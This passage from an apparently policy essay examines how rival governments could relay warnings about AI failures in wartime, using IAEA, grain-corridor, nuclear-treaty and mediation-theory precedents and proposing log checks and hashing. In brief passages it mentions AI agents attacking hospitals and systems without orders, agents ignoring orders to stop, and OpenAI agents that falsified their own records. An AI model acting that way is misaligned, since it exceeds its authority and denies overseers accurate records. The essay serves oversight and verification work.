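Such agreements take time. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2025) reported that the plant had been without external power for four weeks when repairs began under a ceasefire in October 2025. Repairs to another line, across the Dnipro River, needed several months of negotiation and then mine clearance. World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* describes one agency team watching the work from the plant's side of the front line and another from the opposite bank. The agency had arranged eight local ceasefires by 15 October 2026, according to UNN's *A local ceasefire has taken effect near the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. After one of the earlier ones, Grossi said in a statement on ReliefWeb that an accident "would be in no one's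 interest", which fairly summarizes why both governments keep agreeing.

Russia and Ukraine have not permanently agreed to spare the power lines that supply the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Technicians repaired equipment under the eighth ceasefire, but fighting destroyed it within about a month, according to The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026). On 25 November the plant lost its external power for the 28th time since the invasion, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was negotiating a ninth ceasefire, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel to run its generators for more than ten days, which gives diplomats time to negotiate. The victim of a fast-moving AI failure might have no similar backup to rely on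 during negotiations.

Grossi also avoids saying who attacks the plant. In November 2026 he explained that his agency has a technical mandate and can comment only on what it can independently verify, according to Javan Online's *توجیه گروسی در خصوص عدم محکومیت حملات اوکراین به نیروگاه زاپروژیه* (2026). That restraint probably helps keep his staff in the plant, which they can reach only with Russia's cooperation. But a government whose port had just lost power would most want to know whose AI system had caused the outage and whether anyone had ordered it. An organisation that behaved like the IAEA could deliver Washington's admission but would probably decline to say whether it was true.

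### How the agency lost access in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency's main task in Iran was to check how much uranium the country had enriched and where it was kept. Its inspectors reported to a board of governors on which the United States sits. On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States later struck the nuclear plants at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow.

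The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation and accused the agency of helping the attackers, a charge Director General Rafael Grossi said he would "vigorously reject" (Massoud, 2025). The two sides signed an agreement in Cairo that September on restarting inspections. By November, according to Grossi's statement to the agency's board, inspectors had visited many of the sites that had not been bombed, but they had still not seen the three that the United States had struck (IAEA, 2025).

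The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this time inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month. In November the agency still could not account for 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is close to the grade needed for a bomb.

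The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action had followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months. The United States had also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said might tempt inspectors to spy. Even if the agency had done nothing wrong, its reports would have shown Iran's enemies what their bombs had missed. Russia and Ukraine don't have this problem at Zaporizhzhia, because both armies know where the reactors are, and a report on a damaged power line mostly helps prevent an accident.

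The agency still did the work that Iran found useful or harmless. Its emergency centre operated during the first days of the 2026 bombing, despite poor communications, and was in constant touch with a regional radiation-monitoring network, Grossi told the board in March (IAEA, 2026). Iran cooperated at Bushehr, a Russian-built plant where an accident could contaminate the Gulf. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, Iranian officials were even discussing equipment to monitor the transfer of used fuel there.

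If an AI body both inspected laboratories and passed on warnings, a belligerent that expelled the inspectors might stop answering the warnings too. During a war, China would have good reason to refuse an inspector who reported to an organisation with American members, because a list of the laboratories with the most advanced models would also be a list of targets. The two jobs would be safer in separate organisations, or at least with separate staff.

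### Grain ships and the centre in Istanbul

In the summer of 2022 more than 20 million tonnes of grain was stuck in Ukraine because the Russian navy had closed the country's Black Sea ports and Ukraine had mined the approaches. On 22 July Russia and Ukraine agreed to let ships collect it. Neither would sign with the other, so each signed a separate copy with Turkey and the UN. A Joint Coordination Centre opened in Istanbul five days later, with Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN staff in one building.

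The centre scheduled ships going to and from three Ukrainian ports. Before a ship entered the Black Sea, inspectors from the four delegations boarded it near Istanbul to make sure it wasn't carrying weapons. The centre gave the ship's movements to the military authorities on both sides and tracked it along an agreed corridor. Warships, military aircraft and drones had to stay at least ten nautical miles away. After the ship had loaded, inspectors examined it again on the way out.

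Ships made about a thousand outbound voyages in less than a year and carried almost 33 million tonnes of food. China received about a quarter of it, more than any other country.

The arrangement survived one serious crisis. Russia suspended its participation on 29 October 2022, after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea. The other three delegations kept ships moving, and the UN staff told the Russians which ships were sailing. The UN and one mediating government then helped to obtain a written promise from Ukraine not to use the corridor for military operations. Russia accepted the promise and returned on 2 November.

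Russia left the Black Sea Grain Initiative for good on 17 July 2023. The agreement first ran for 120 days and could be renewed unless a party objected, but Russia had accepted extensions of only 60 days that March and May. Ships could not be inspected without Russian inspectors, and the number of inspections had fallen by more than half since the previous autumn. The UN had signed a separate memorandum promising to help Russia export its own food and fertiliser. Russia complained that this had achieved little, chiefly because Western sanctions still kept its agricultural bank out of the SWIFT payment system. The UN could not order European governments or private banks to change that. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa within days of the agreement's end.

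The centre was well set up as a technical body, with staff from both belligerents and a precise task, but Russia did not benefit from the shipments themselves. An exchange of AI warnings would be stronger on this point, since each government would gain directly from learning that the system in its power grid was a runaway and how to stop it. However, the side whose systems failed more often would send more notices than it received, and might ask for something else in return.

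### The Arctic Council stopped and the climate panel did not

The Arctic Council stopped work within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although no two of its members were fighting each other. The eight countries with Arctic territory had founded the council in 1996 to cooperate on the environment and development, and its founding declaration excludes military security from the council's work. Russia held the rotating chair, and on 3 March the other seven members said they would not travel there for meetings and paused their participation in all its work. In June they restarted projects that did not involve Russia.

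Norway took over as chair of the Arctic Council in May 2023, and the members worked out how to make decisions by written correspondence. In early 2024 the expert groups began to resume online meetings, with Russians taking part. A narrow mandate had evidently not been enough to keep the council going. Attending a meeting in Russia would have looked like approval of the Russian government, and the other seven members could stay away without immediate harm to themselves.

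When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, both countries were taking part in a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for 195 governments. Delegates had been reviewing the summary of a major report line by line, online, since 14 February. Svitlana Krakovska, who led the Ukrainian delegation, was in Kyiv as the city came under attack. In the closing session, Oleg Anisimov, a Russian delegate, apologised on behalf of Russians who had not been able to prevent the war. The governments approved the summary on 27 February, and the panel published it the next day.

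The IPCC had the advantage that its report was nearly finished and its meeting was online. It also had much less to do than the agency at Zaporizhzhia, since it carried no messages between Kyiv and Moscow and nobody's safety that week depended on its answers. The war in Ukraine did not lead the United States to leave the panel, but a change of policy in Washington did, when President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from it and dozens of other international bodies in January 2026.

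### The 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents

None of these bodies sends warnings about AI, but the IAEA administers a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not admit it publicly until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the treaty five months after the explosion. China joined it in 1987 and the United States in 1988.

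The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The state concerned must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what has happened, when and where. It may notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. The treaty sets no deadline in hours.

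The state must promptly provide more detail, including the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, the likely course of the release and any steps to protect the public. It should update this information as the emergency develops and answer affected countries' questions as far as it reasonably can. Each government names a contact point that is always available, and the agency keeps a current list of these and has its own contact point. When the agency receives a notice, it must inform its members and other affected states without delay.

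Nuclear weapons fall outside the duty because they are not on the treaty's list of covered facilities and activities, though no clause exempts them. Article 3 provides only that states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The nuclear powers promised in 1986 to do so voluntarily. The Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) told the agency in a note that China would report accidents outside the list that might spread radiation across borders.

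The duty to report a nuclear accident continues in wartime. Novotná and Handrlica, who teach law in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, argue in *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* that the treaty does not distinguish between accidents in peaceful operation and accidents caused by armed conflict. But its drafters did not foresee a foreign army occupying a power station, so the text does not settle whether Russia or Ukraine would have to report an accident at Zaporizhzhia. Novotná and Handrlica conclude that Russia would, because it controls the plant and could find out what had happened. Ukraine's regulator has said that it could not report an accident there promptly, according to UNN.

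Governments can also ignore the treaty in peacetime. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied any accident. The levels outside Russia were too low to harm anyone, so lawyers could dispute whether the treaty applied.

### Adapting the treaty to AI

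An AI version could copy much of this. A government would have to send a notice at once when an AI system under its jurisdiction or control was causing serious harm in another country, or was likely to. It could send the notice directly or through an international office that kept an up-to-date list of contacts.

Some parts would need rewriting because a notice sent through the IAEA goes to every member, and a belligerent would be unlikely to want every government to learn that it had lost control of an AI system. The office would need permission to pass a notice to one country and keep it from the rest. The 1986 treaty lets a state supply the later details in confidence, but not the first notice.

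Control is also harder to determine with software. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, somebody in Thailand downloads it, and that copy begins attacking American hospitals. If the country with practical control has to report, as Novotná and Handrlica propose for Zaporizhzhia, the duty falls on Thailand, which may know nothing about it. China would know the model best but might not know that this copy was running. A treaty could ask the country where the system runs to send the notice and the developer's country to answer technical questions.

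Radiation detectors help the nuclear treaty work, and AI has no equivalent. A government that hides a large release has to expect its neighbours to detect it and trace the wind back to the source, as Sweden did after Chernobyl in 1986. Investigators can often see what an AI agent has damaged without being able to tell whose it was, so a government that kept quiet would be more likely to avoid being identified.

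The nuclear treaty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading includes the reactors of warships. An AI treaty could likewise define its scope by the model rather than the user, so that it covered a commercial model even if a navy ran it. Neither defence ministry would welcome that, and a voluntary promise like the Chinese one of 1986 is more realistic for systems that the armed forces have built or altered. But these systems are the most likely to frighten an enemy in a war, so the treaty's coverage would have a large gap.

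A treaty would also be harder to leave than the grain agreement, which Moscow could end by declining to renew it. Withdrawal from the 1986 treaty takes effect a year after a state gives notice. A belligerent could still violate a treaty with the same rule, but it could not lawfully withdraw in the first week of a war.

### One organisation on each side

The United States belongs to the Network of AI safety institutes, but China does not. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in the city. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The United States is not a member. The founding members include Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan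 and Laos, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten members in Africa and twelve in Asia.

The signing was the first formal step towards launching the organisation. The agreement calls it an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and help AI develop safely and fairly. The announcements mention no system for reporting incidents. The organisation might build one, and its members might well use it among themselves. But during a war with China, Washington would be unlikely to send a notice about a failing American system to an office in Shanghai, just as Beijing would not send its notices to the Network.

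Two rival organisations might still be of some use. Each could train its members to describe incidents in the same terms, if somebody persuaded both organisations to agree on the terms. The grain agreement suggests they could do this without recognising each other, by each signing an identical text with the UN. Guterres attended the Shanghai ceremony, and the UN is one of the few organisations whose membership covers both camps.

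The danger is that countries will come to see the Network as American and the Shanghai agreement as Chinese. Pakistan has already signed the Shanghai agreement, which might matter to Washington if Pakistan offered to carry an AI warning. Singapore and Britain have a similar problem with Beijing because they belong to the Network.

### An operations room for AI

The table compares the IAEA with the bodies that deal with AI. A duty office here means staff who can receive and pass on a notice at any hour.

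| Body | Who takes part | Duty office | Duty to report accidents | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Both governments | Yes | Yes, for nuclear accidents | Vienna |
| UN panel | Scientists from both countries; Washington opposed their appointment | No | No | Online and at UN meetings |
| International AI Safety Report | A Chinese adviser; no American support | No | No | Support staff in Britain |
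| The Network | United States only | No | No | Britain coordinates |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | None announced | None announced | Shanghai |

The UN panel and the Safety Report most resemble the IPCC, and they could probably keep publishing during a war as the IPCC did. They could not do what the IAEA does at Zaporizhzhia, because they have no staff on site. The Network's institutes have the engineers for that kind of work, but they work for governments that would mostly be on one side.

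The nearest thing to an operations room may be the existing contacts between computer emergency teams, the specialists who respond to hacking. Hundreds of these teams, including American and Chinese ones, belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). The forum has a narrow technical purpose, and its members have strong reasons to warn one another. But it is an American non-profit company. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in September 2019 because of American export controls, and all its Russian and Belarusian teams in March 2022. In a war, a body under the law of one belligerent would probably have to cut off the other's experts when the two sides had urgent matters to discuss.

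A UN office would be harder for one side to control, but either side could still influence it. The United States and China are together responsible for more than two-fifths of the UN's regular budget. The UN's headquarters is in New York, where the United States decides who gets a visa. China also has reason to be wary of the UN, because the American-led force it fought in Korea carried the UN flag. An office in Geneva or Vienna, with a small staff from other countries and funding paid in advance, would be less exposed to pressure.

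The UN has already built part of what such an office would need. In May 2024 it opened a directory in which governments name a diplomat and a technical expert to contact about cyber incidents. More than a hundred countries had signed up by then, and the UN's disarmament office sends the contacts test messages to check that they respond. Members are not obliged to report anything, and the directory has no engineers who could explain a notice. Adding a contact for AI incidents would cost very little, and a duty officer in Geneva could then forward a notice between two governments that had stopped writing to each other.

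The office would also have to be somewhere the war did not reach. In 1925 the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, opened a bureau in Singapore that collected reports of plague, cholera and smallpox from Asian ports by telegraph and broadcast them by radio. Ships' doctors and port officials relied on it. The bureau closed in 1942, when Japan captured the city.

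## Whether a relayed warning would be sent, believed and in time

A duty office in Geneva could stay open throughout a war and still receive no AI warnings to forward, because a government must first decide to send one. That government would be telling an enemy about its own failure while trying to hide its other weaknesses. The enemy would then have to believe the warning in time to change what it did next.

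### When a government would own up

A government has reason to send an incident notice when it fears retaliation for the accident, or damage spreading back to its own country, more than what the notice will reveal. In a limited war, the fear of retaliation depends on the target. If an American AI agent disabled a radar station that American aircraft were about to bomb, Washington would have nothing to explain. But if the agent shut down hospitals on the Chinese mainland, Beijing might conclude that Washington had stopped sparing civilians, and stop sparing them too. Notices are therefore most likely after accidents that break a limit both sides have been keeping.

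A government gains less by staying silent about an AI attack from its country in war than in peace, because the victim will already suspect the enemy. When an AI attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could not tell whose it was. A Chinese hospital attacked during a war with the United States would assume the AI was American, so Washington would gain little by saying nothing, unless criminals or another country were also plausible suspects.

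A government may not warn others even when the damage spreads back to its own country, which ought also to be a strong motive. In the best-known case, in June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. Several Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. Moscow denied it and warned nobody. Any warning would have confirmed that Russia had attacked Ukraine. Many wartime AI failures would have the same problem, because they would start as ordered operations that went further than anyone intended, and a government could hardly report the excess without admitting the operation.

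A notice also reveals the sender's strengths, a kind of disclosure Guest and Williams warn about. A government that admits its agent got into a closed hospital network without orders shows the enemy that it could order the same intrusion. The officer who lost control of the agent may fear for his career, and the company that built it may fear for its contracts, but ministers can consider sending a notice only after one of the two reports the incident.

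The calculation is different for safety know-how. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, in the early 1960s. Washington could explain the early versions without revealing how its weapons worked, and it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. A simple, general method for shutting down a runaway agent might meet the same conditions. Few other AI safety methods would, and a country that believed it was ahead would worry about helping its rival catch up.

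### What the enemy might do with it

A warning about a failure may show the receiver where to attack. If Beijing warned American ships that the AI controlling some of its coastal defences was behaving unpredictably, it would probably leave out their location, which would make the warning much less useful.

The receiver may also suspect a trick. A request that a hospital disconnect its network, or install a repair supplied by the enemy, would look like the second stage of an attack. Bucknall and colleagues worry that rivals could hide backdoors in infrastructure they develop together in peacetime, and software from an enemy in wartime would be far more suspect. A sender could make its notice easier to accept by recommending only steps the receiver can take with its own tools, such as cancelling a password or restoring a system from backup.

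In April 1941 Winston Churchill tried to warn Joseph Stalin that German forces were moving towards the Soviet border. On 3 April he sent a short message for the British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, to deliver. Cripps thought it would do more harm than good, argued with London, and did not hand it to a deputy foreign minister until 19 April. The warning was accurate, but Britain stood to gain if Stalin acted on it. Stalin suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into its war, and he discounted the warning along with many others. Germany invaded on 22 June.

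Reassurance from a rival sometimes works. According to Ruhl, American defence officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack that October. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the defence line to promise his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. No clash followed, but the two countries were at peace and Chinese officers could see for themselves that no attack was coming. A government explaining an AI accident during a war would be asking its enemy to take its word about damage that had already happened.

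### Whether a go-between makes it more believable

Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out what a mediator can add. None of them had AI in mind. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what the mediator knows and what the two sides are hiding.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003; working paper, 2002) concerns a state that holds something its opponent wants and does not know whether the opponent would fight for it. A mediator has some information about this, possibly wrong. The state concedes more, and war is less likely, if the mediator says the opponent will fight than if it says the opponent will not. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always say the opponent will fight, so the state learns nothing from it.

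Kydd concludes that a state will believe a call for restraint only from a mediator that partly shares its interests, because such a mediator would have encouraged it to stand firm if that were safe. A mediator too biased towards the state also lacks credibility, because it would recommend standing firm whatever it knew. In one of Kydd's cases, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's rulers in 1982 that Britain would fight for the Falklands, and they did not believe him because Washington leaned towards Britain. In the other, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in 1999 that NATO was ready to invade Kosovo, and Milošević could trust the warning because Russia leaned towards Serbia. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months by then, which may have persuaded him more than Chernomyrdin did.

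The argument is awkward for neutral countries when applied to AI, because a Swiss engineer who wanted above all to prevent escalation would have a reason to call every incident an accident. Beijing might put more trust in Pakistan's judgement that an American incident was an accident, and Washington in Britain's judgement of a Chinese one. Britain's closeness to Washington would make Beijing doubt most British messages, but it would be useful to Beijing whenever China needed Washington to believe it, though China would first have to show the British its records.

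Reputation may reduce the need for a sympathetic mediator. In Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), a mediator trying to make two sides trust each other fails in a single encounter if it wants only cooperation or is biased towards either side. A mediator that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited bias. The Swiss have a reputation for delivering messages faithfully, but nobody yet has one for judging AI failures. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democracies face greater consequences for deceiving the parties because their press is more likely to find out, though in wartime journalists might never see the evidence.

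### Mediators who know only what they hear

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, study a mediator that knows only what the two sides tell it and cannot check their claims or offer rewards and punishments. Each side knows how costly a war would be for itself but not for its opponent, and either can always refuse a settlement and fight. Fey and Ramsay prove that such a mediator cannot bring about any outcome that the two sides could not have reached by talking directly, whatever its sympathies and however many private meetings it holds.

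Their simplest example shows why. Two countries dispute a territory, and we can set the first country's chance of winning a war at 40%. Fighting would cost the first country a tenth of what the territory is worth. It would cost the second country either a tenth or a half, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. If the first country asks for 50% of the territory, the second will accept in either case. If it asks for 90%, the second will accept only if war would cost it a half. Asking for 90% gets the first country 60% of the territory's value on average, so it makes that demand despite a 50% chance of war.

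A mediator could prevent that war by finding out how much fighting would hurt the second country. But if war would hurt it badly, the second country has every reason to tell the mediator that war would do it little harm, just as it would tell the first country directly, because the first country would then ask for only 50%.

A mediator with its own information may achieve more than one that only relays messages. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American official Robert Gates brought both governments evidence from US intelligence and war games that neither would benefit from fighting. When Fey and Ramsay re-examined data on 688 disputes between states, they found that mediators who only passed on information, without an outside source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

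Their theorem assumes that the two sides can talk. When embassies have closed and nobody answers the hotline, a relay lets them communicate, as the Swiss did in January 2020, but it makes the message no more believable than a telephone call would have. An institute that examined an agent's records would be more like Gates. It would also have more evidence to examine, because an AI system leaves more traces of what it did than a government leaves of its willingness to fight.

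In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) get a more hopeful result for a mediator who also has no information of its own. In their model, each side hides its own strength, which would affect how a war turned out for both. The mediator meets each side privately. It sometimes proposes an equal split even when one side has admitted to being weak, so a strong opponent cannot tell from the proposal whom it is facing. This makes it safer for the weak side to be honest. To discourage bluffing, the mediator must also sometimes walk out when both sides claim to be strong, although war will probably follow.

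Such a mediator prevents more wars than one or two rounds of direct talks if war would be very destructive or the two sides are very unsure of each other's strength. Hörner and colleagues concede that this advantage may disappear if the mediator cannot commit to walking out.

This kind of discretion could help with a technical warning. Suppose Chinese officials told Singapore in confidence that a common training method had made some of their AI agents ignore orders to stop. Singapore could advise both governments to check their own agents for the fault without saying who had found it. Such anonymity could not work for an incident notice, which has to say whose system was involved.

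Laboratory results suggest some caution about mediation. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), volunteers played a version of this game for a share of a resource. They were more willing to admit weakness to a mediator than to each other, as the theory predicts. But they reached peace no more often with a mediator, even when it was a computer programmed with the best possible strategy. Small departures from honesty were enough to undo the benefit, and players lost little by them, with two-thirds of the weaker players losing no more than 5% through their mistakes.

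### A hospital network goes down

A worked example with illustrative numbers shows how much a go-between's word might change the victim's view of an attack. An AI agent from one side shuts down a hospital network on the other, and the victim thinks there is an 80% chance that the attack was deliberate. A government whose AI malfunctioned always denies ordering an attack, while a government that did order one denies it 90% of the time.

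If 1,000 such shutdowns occurred, 800 might be deliberate attacks and 200 accidents. If 720 of the attackers and all 200 of the other governments denied ordering the shutdown, 720 of the 920 denials would be false. A victim who hears a denial should therefore still put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 78%, down only slightly from 80%, because guilty governments deny responsibility almost as often as innocent ones.

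Suppose a third party examines the agent's logs. It clears 90% of true accidents but also 40% of false denials, because some attackers disguise their records well.

| | Deliberate attacks | Accidents | Chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shutdowns | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Sender denies ordering it | 720 | 200 | 78% |
| Checker clears the sender | 288 | 180 | 62% |
| Checker refuses to clear the sender | 432 | 20 | 96% |

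A clearance lowers the estimated probability of an attack, but not below 50%, so a government that retaliates whenever it thinks an attack was more likely than not would still retaliate. To bring the estimate that low, the checker would have to clear fewer than a quarter of false denials. Its ability to recognise honest governments matters much less. A checker that cleared every genuine accident but also 40% of false denials would lower the estimate only to 59%.

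A notice that includes a working way to stop the agent might persuade the victim more than a third party's check would. Game theorists call a bare denial "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing by making it. An attacker that sent a working way to stop the agent would give up the rest of its attack. If 70% of governments with a true accident could supply one and 10% of attackers would, the victim's estimate of the probability of an attack would fall to 36% without any third party. This evidence is strongest while the damage is still going on, because an attacker that had already achieved its aim would give up less by stopping the agent.

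| What changes | Chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|
| Checker clears 10% of false denials instead of 40% | 29% |
| Two checkers, whose mistakes are unrelated, both clear the sender | 42% |
| Victim starts at 60% instead of 80%, and the checker clears the sender | 38% |
| Sender supplies a way to stop the agent, with no checker | 36% |
| Sender supplies a way to stop the agent, and the checker clears it | 20% |

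Published research could help with the starting estimate. A government whose engineers had read before the war that AI agents sometimes attack systems nobody told them to touch would give more weight to an accident from the start. The American and Chinese documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared already shared a concern about unreliable systems. But if the enemy had deliberately hit two hospitals the week before, the victim's starting estimate that the new attack was deliberate would be well above 80%, whatever its engineers had read.

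An innocent government also takes a risk by accepting a checker. In the example, the checker wrongly refuses to clear one true accident in ten, and the victim's estimate that the incident was an attack then rises to 96%. In Kydd's model, all governments can end up accepting a mediator, because everyone assumes that a government that refuses has something to hide. This pressure would be weaker after an AI incident, because a government that had a genuine accident might refuse a checker to protect military secrets, and an attacker could give the same excuse.

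### Hours, days and weeks

Before the 1963 hotline, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent telegrams to a messenger, and Ruhl describes the ambassador hoping the young man would not stop to chat on the way. The routes for a notice about the hospital would differ in speed almost as much as that messenger and the hotline did. The table gives a time budget in hours.

| | Direct line with staff on duty | Neutral embassy | Institute that checks logs | Published report |
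|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out whose agent it was | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Approving the message | 2 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Checking or writing | 0 | 0 | 24 | 336 |
| Delivering it | Minutes | 4 | 4 | Minutes |
| Reaching the person who decides | 1 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | About 9 | About 15 | About 43 | About 390 |
| Answer to a first question | 1 more | 48 more | 6 more | Uncertain |
| Who learns of the failure | The enemy | The enemy and one foreign ministry | The enemy, the institute and probably its government | Everyone |

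Most of these figures are assumptions. The embassy's delivery time and the two-day wait for an answer roughly follow the exchange between Washington and Tehran in January 2020. The UN panel took about six weeks to write its preliminary report, so two weeks for a short brief is optimistic. Six hours to trace the agent may be the most optimistic assumption, since OpenAI took about a week.

If tracing took a week, the choice of messenger would hardly matter. The notice would reach the decision-maker after 171 hours by the direct line and after 177 through the ambassador. Governments would then save far more time by labelling their agents and keeping good records than by improving the line. An outside institute could also help the sender understand its own system. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who goes back and forth between two parties and privately helps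 each to discover gradually what a settlement is worth to it. A government that did not yet know what its agent had done could benefit from a similar private conversation with engineers who had seen the model misbehave before.

If the trace is quick, it would be best to use two routes in turn. After nine hours, a notice on the direct line could tell the hospital which passwords to cancel, and the institute's findings would follow 34 hours later. Beijing would have to hold its fire for a day and a half with only the notice to go on, which is another reason to include something useful in it. The encrypted apps that Pakistan used in 2026 might cut the time an ambassador takes from seven hours to one. The existing defence line, with its 48-hour rule, would be slower than the institute.

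The easiest delay to overlook is inside the receiving government. In January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before officers concluded that the rocket was heading out to sea. Russia and the West were on good terms at the time. During a war, a Chinese foreign ministry official who received an American notice would have to get it to the right office and also convince officers who expected a trick.

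### What a checker would have to see

The share of false denials that get past the checker, 40% in the example, depends on what evidence the checker sees. The Hugging Face break-in suggests what evidence the checker might ask for, though no list of such evidence has official standing.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and task | Whether anyone told it to attack a hospital | The purpose of the operation |
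| A timed record of its commands | How it got from its task to the hospital | Hacking methods and unpublished software flaws |
| Traffic records from a separate machine | Whether the agent or its owner altered the first record | The layout of the sender's network |
| The same model, for repeat tests | Whether it goes astray again in similar conditions | How capable the model is |
| The hospital's own records | What the agent did after it got in | Weaknesses in the victim's defences |

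The victim also has secrets to protect, so both sides would have to trust the checker. Even with everything in the table, the checker could not rule out an order given by telephone. It could establish that an agent had behaved as if it were malfunctioning, but an attacker could have set the agent up to fail in a way that helped the attacker. Better records would therefore reduce the 40%, though probably not to zero.

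Negotiators have faced this problem with nuclear weapons. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or a red light. Inspectors would learn whether the contents met an agreed description, but nothing about the weapon's design. The governments never put the equipment into use.

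In an AI version, the checker might visit the sender's premises, read the logs on a machine that never left the room, and take away only an answer in an agreed form, such as "cleared" or "not cleared". The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, offers a possible model for preventing either side from tampering. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the visiting aircraft beforehand or supply its own, and that the treaty fixed how much detail the sensors could record. A sender could likewise supply the computer and inspect the checker's software, and the two sides could agree to limit what the software could read. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research to be one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to work on together, so Washington and Beijing might be able to test such an arrangement in peacetime.

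Cryptography offers ways to reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a government could prove that a search of its records had found no order to attack the hospital. The proof would take a lot of computing for large sets of records, and it would cover only the records the government had chosen to search.

Cryptographic hashes would be simpler. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a record, and changing even one letter of the record produces a different string. A separate machine could hash an agent's logs as they were written and send the hashes to a neutral country, which would learn almost nothing from them. The sender could later disclose only the pages about the hospital, and the checker could confirm that nobody had altered them since they were hashed. Hashes would not expose an agent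 that had falsified its records from the start, as OpenAI's agents did, unless the separate machine kept its own account of the traffic. The sender would also have to start depositing hashes before the accident, and probably before the war.
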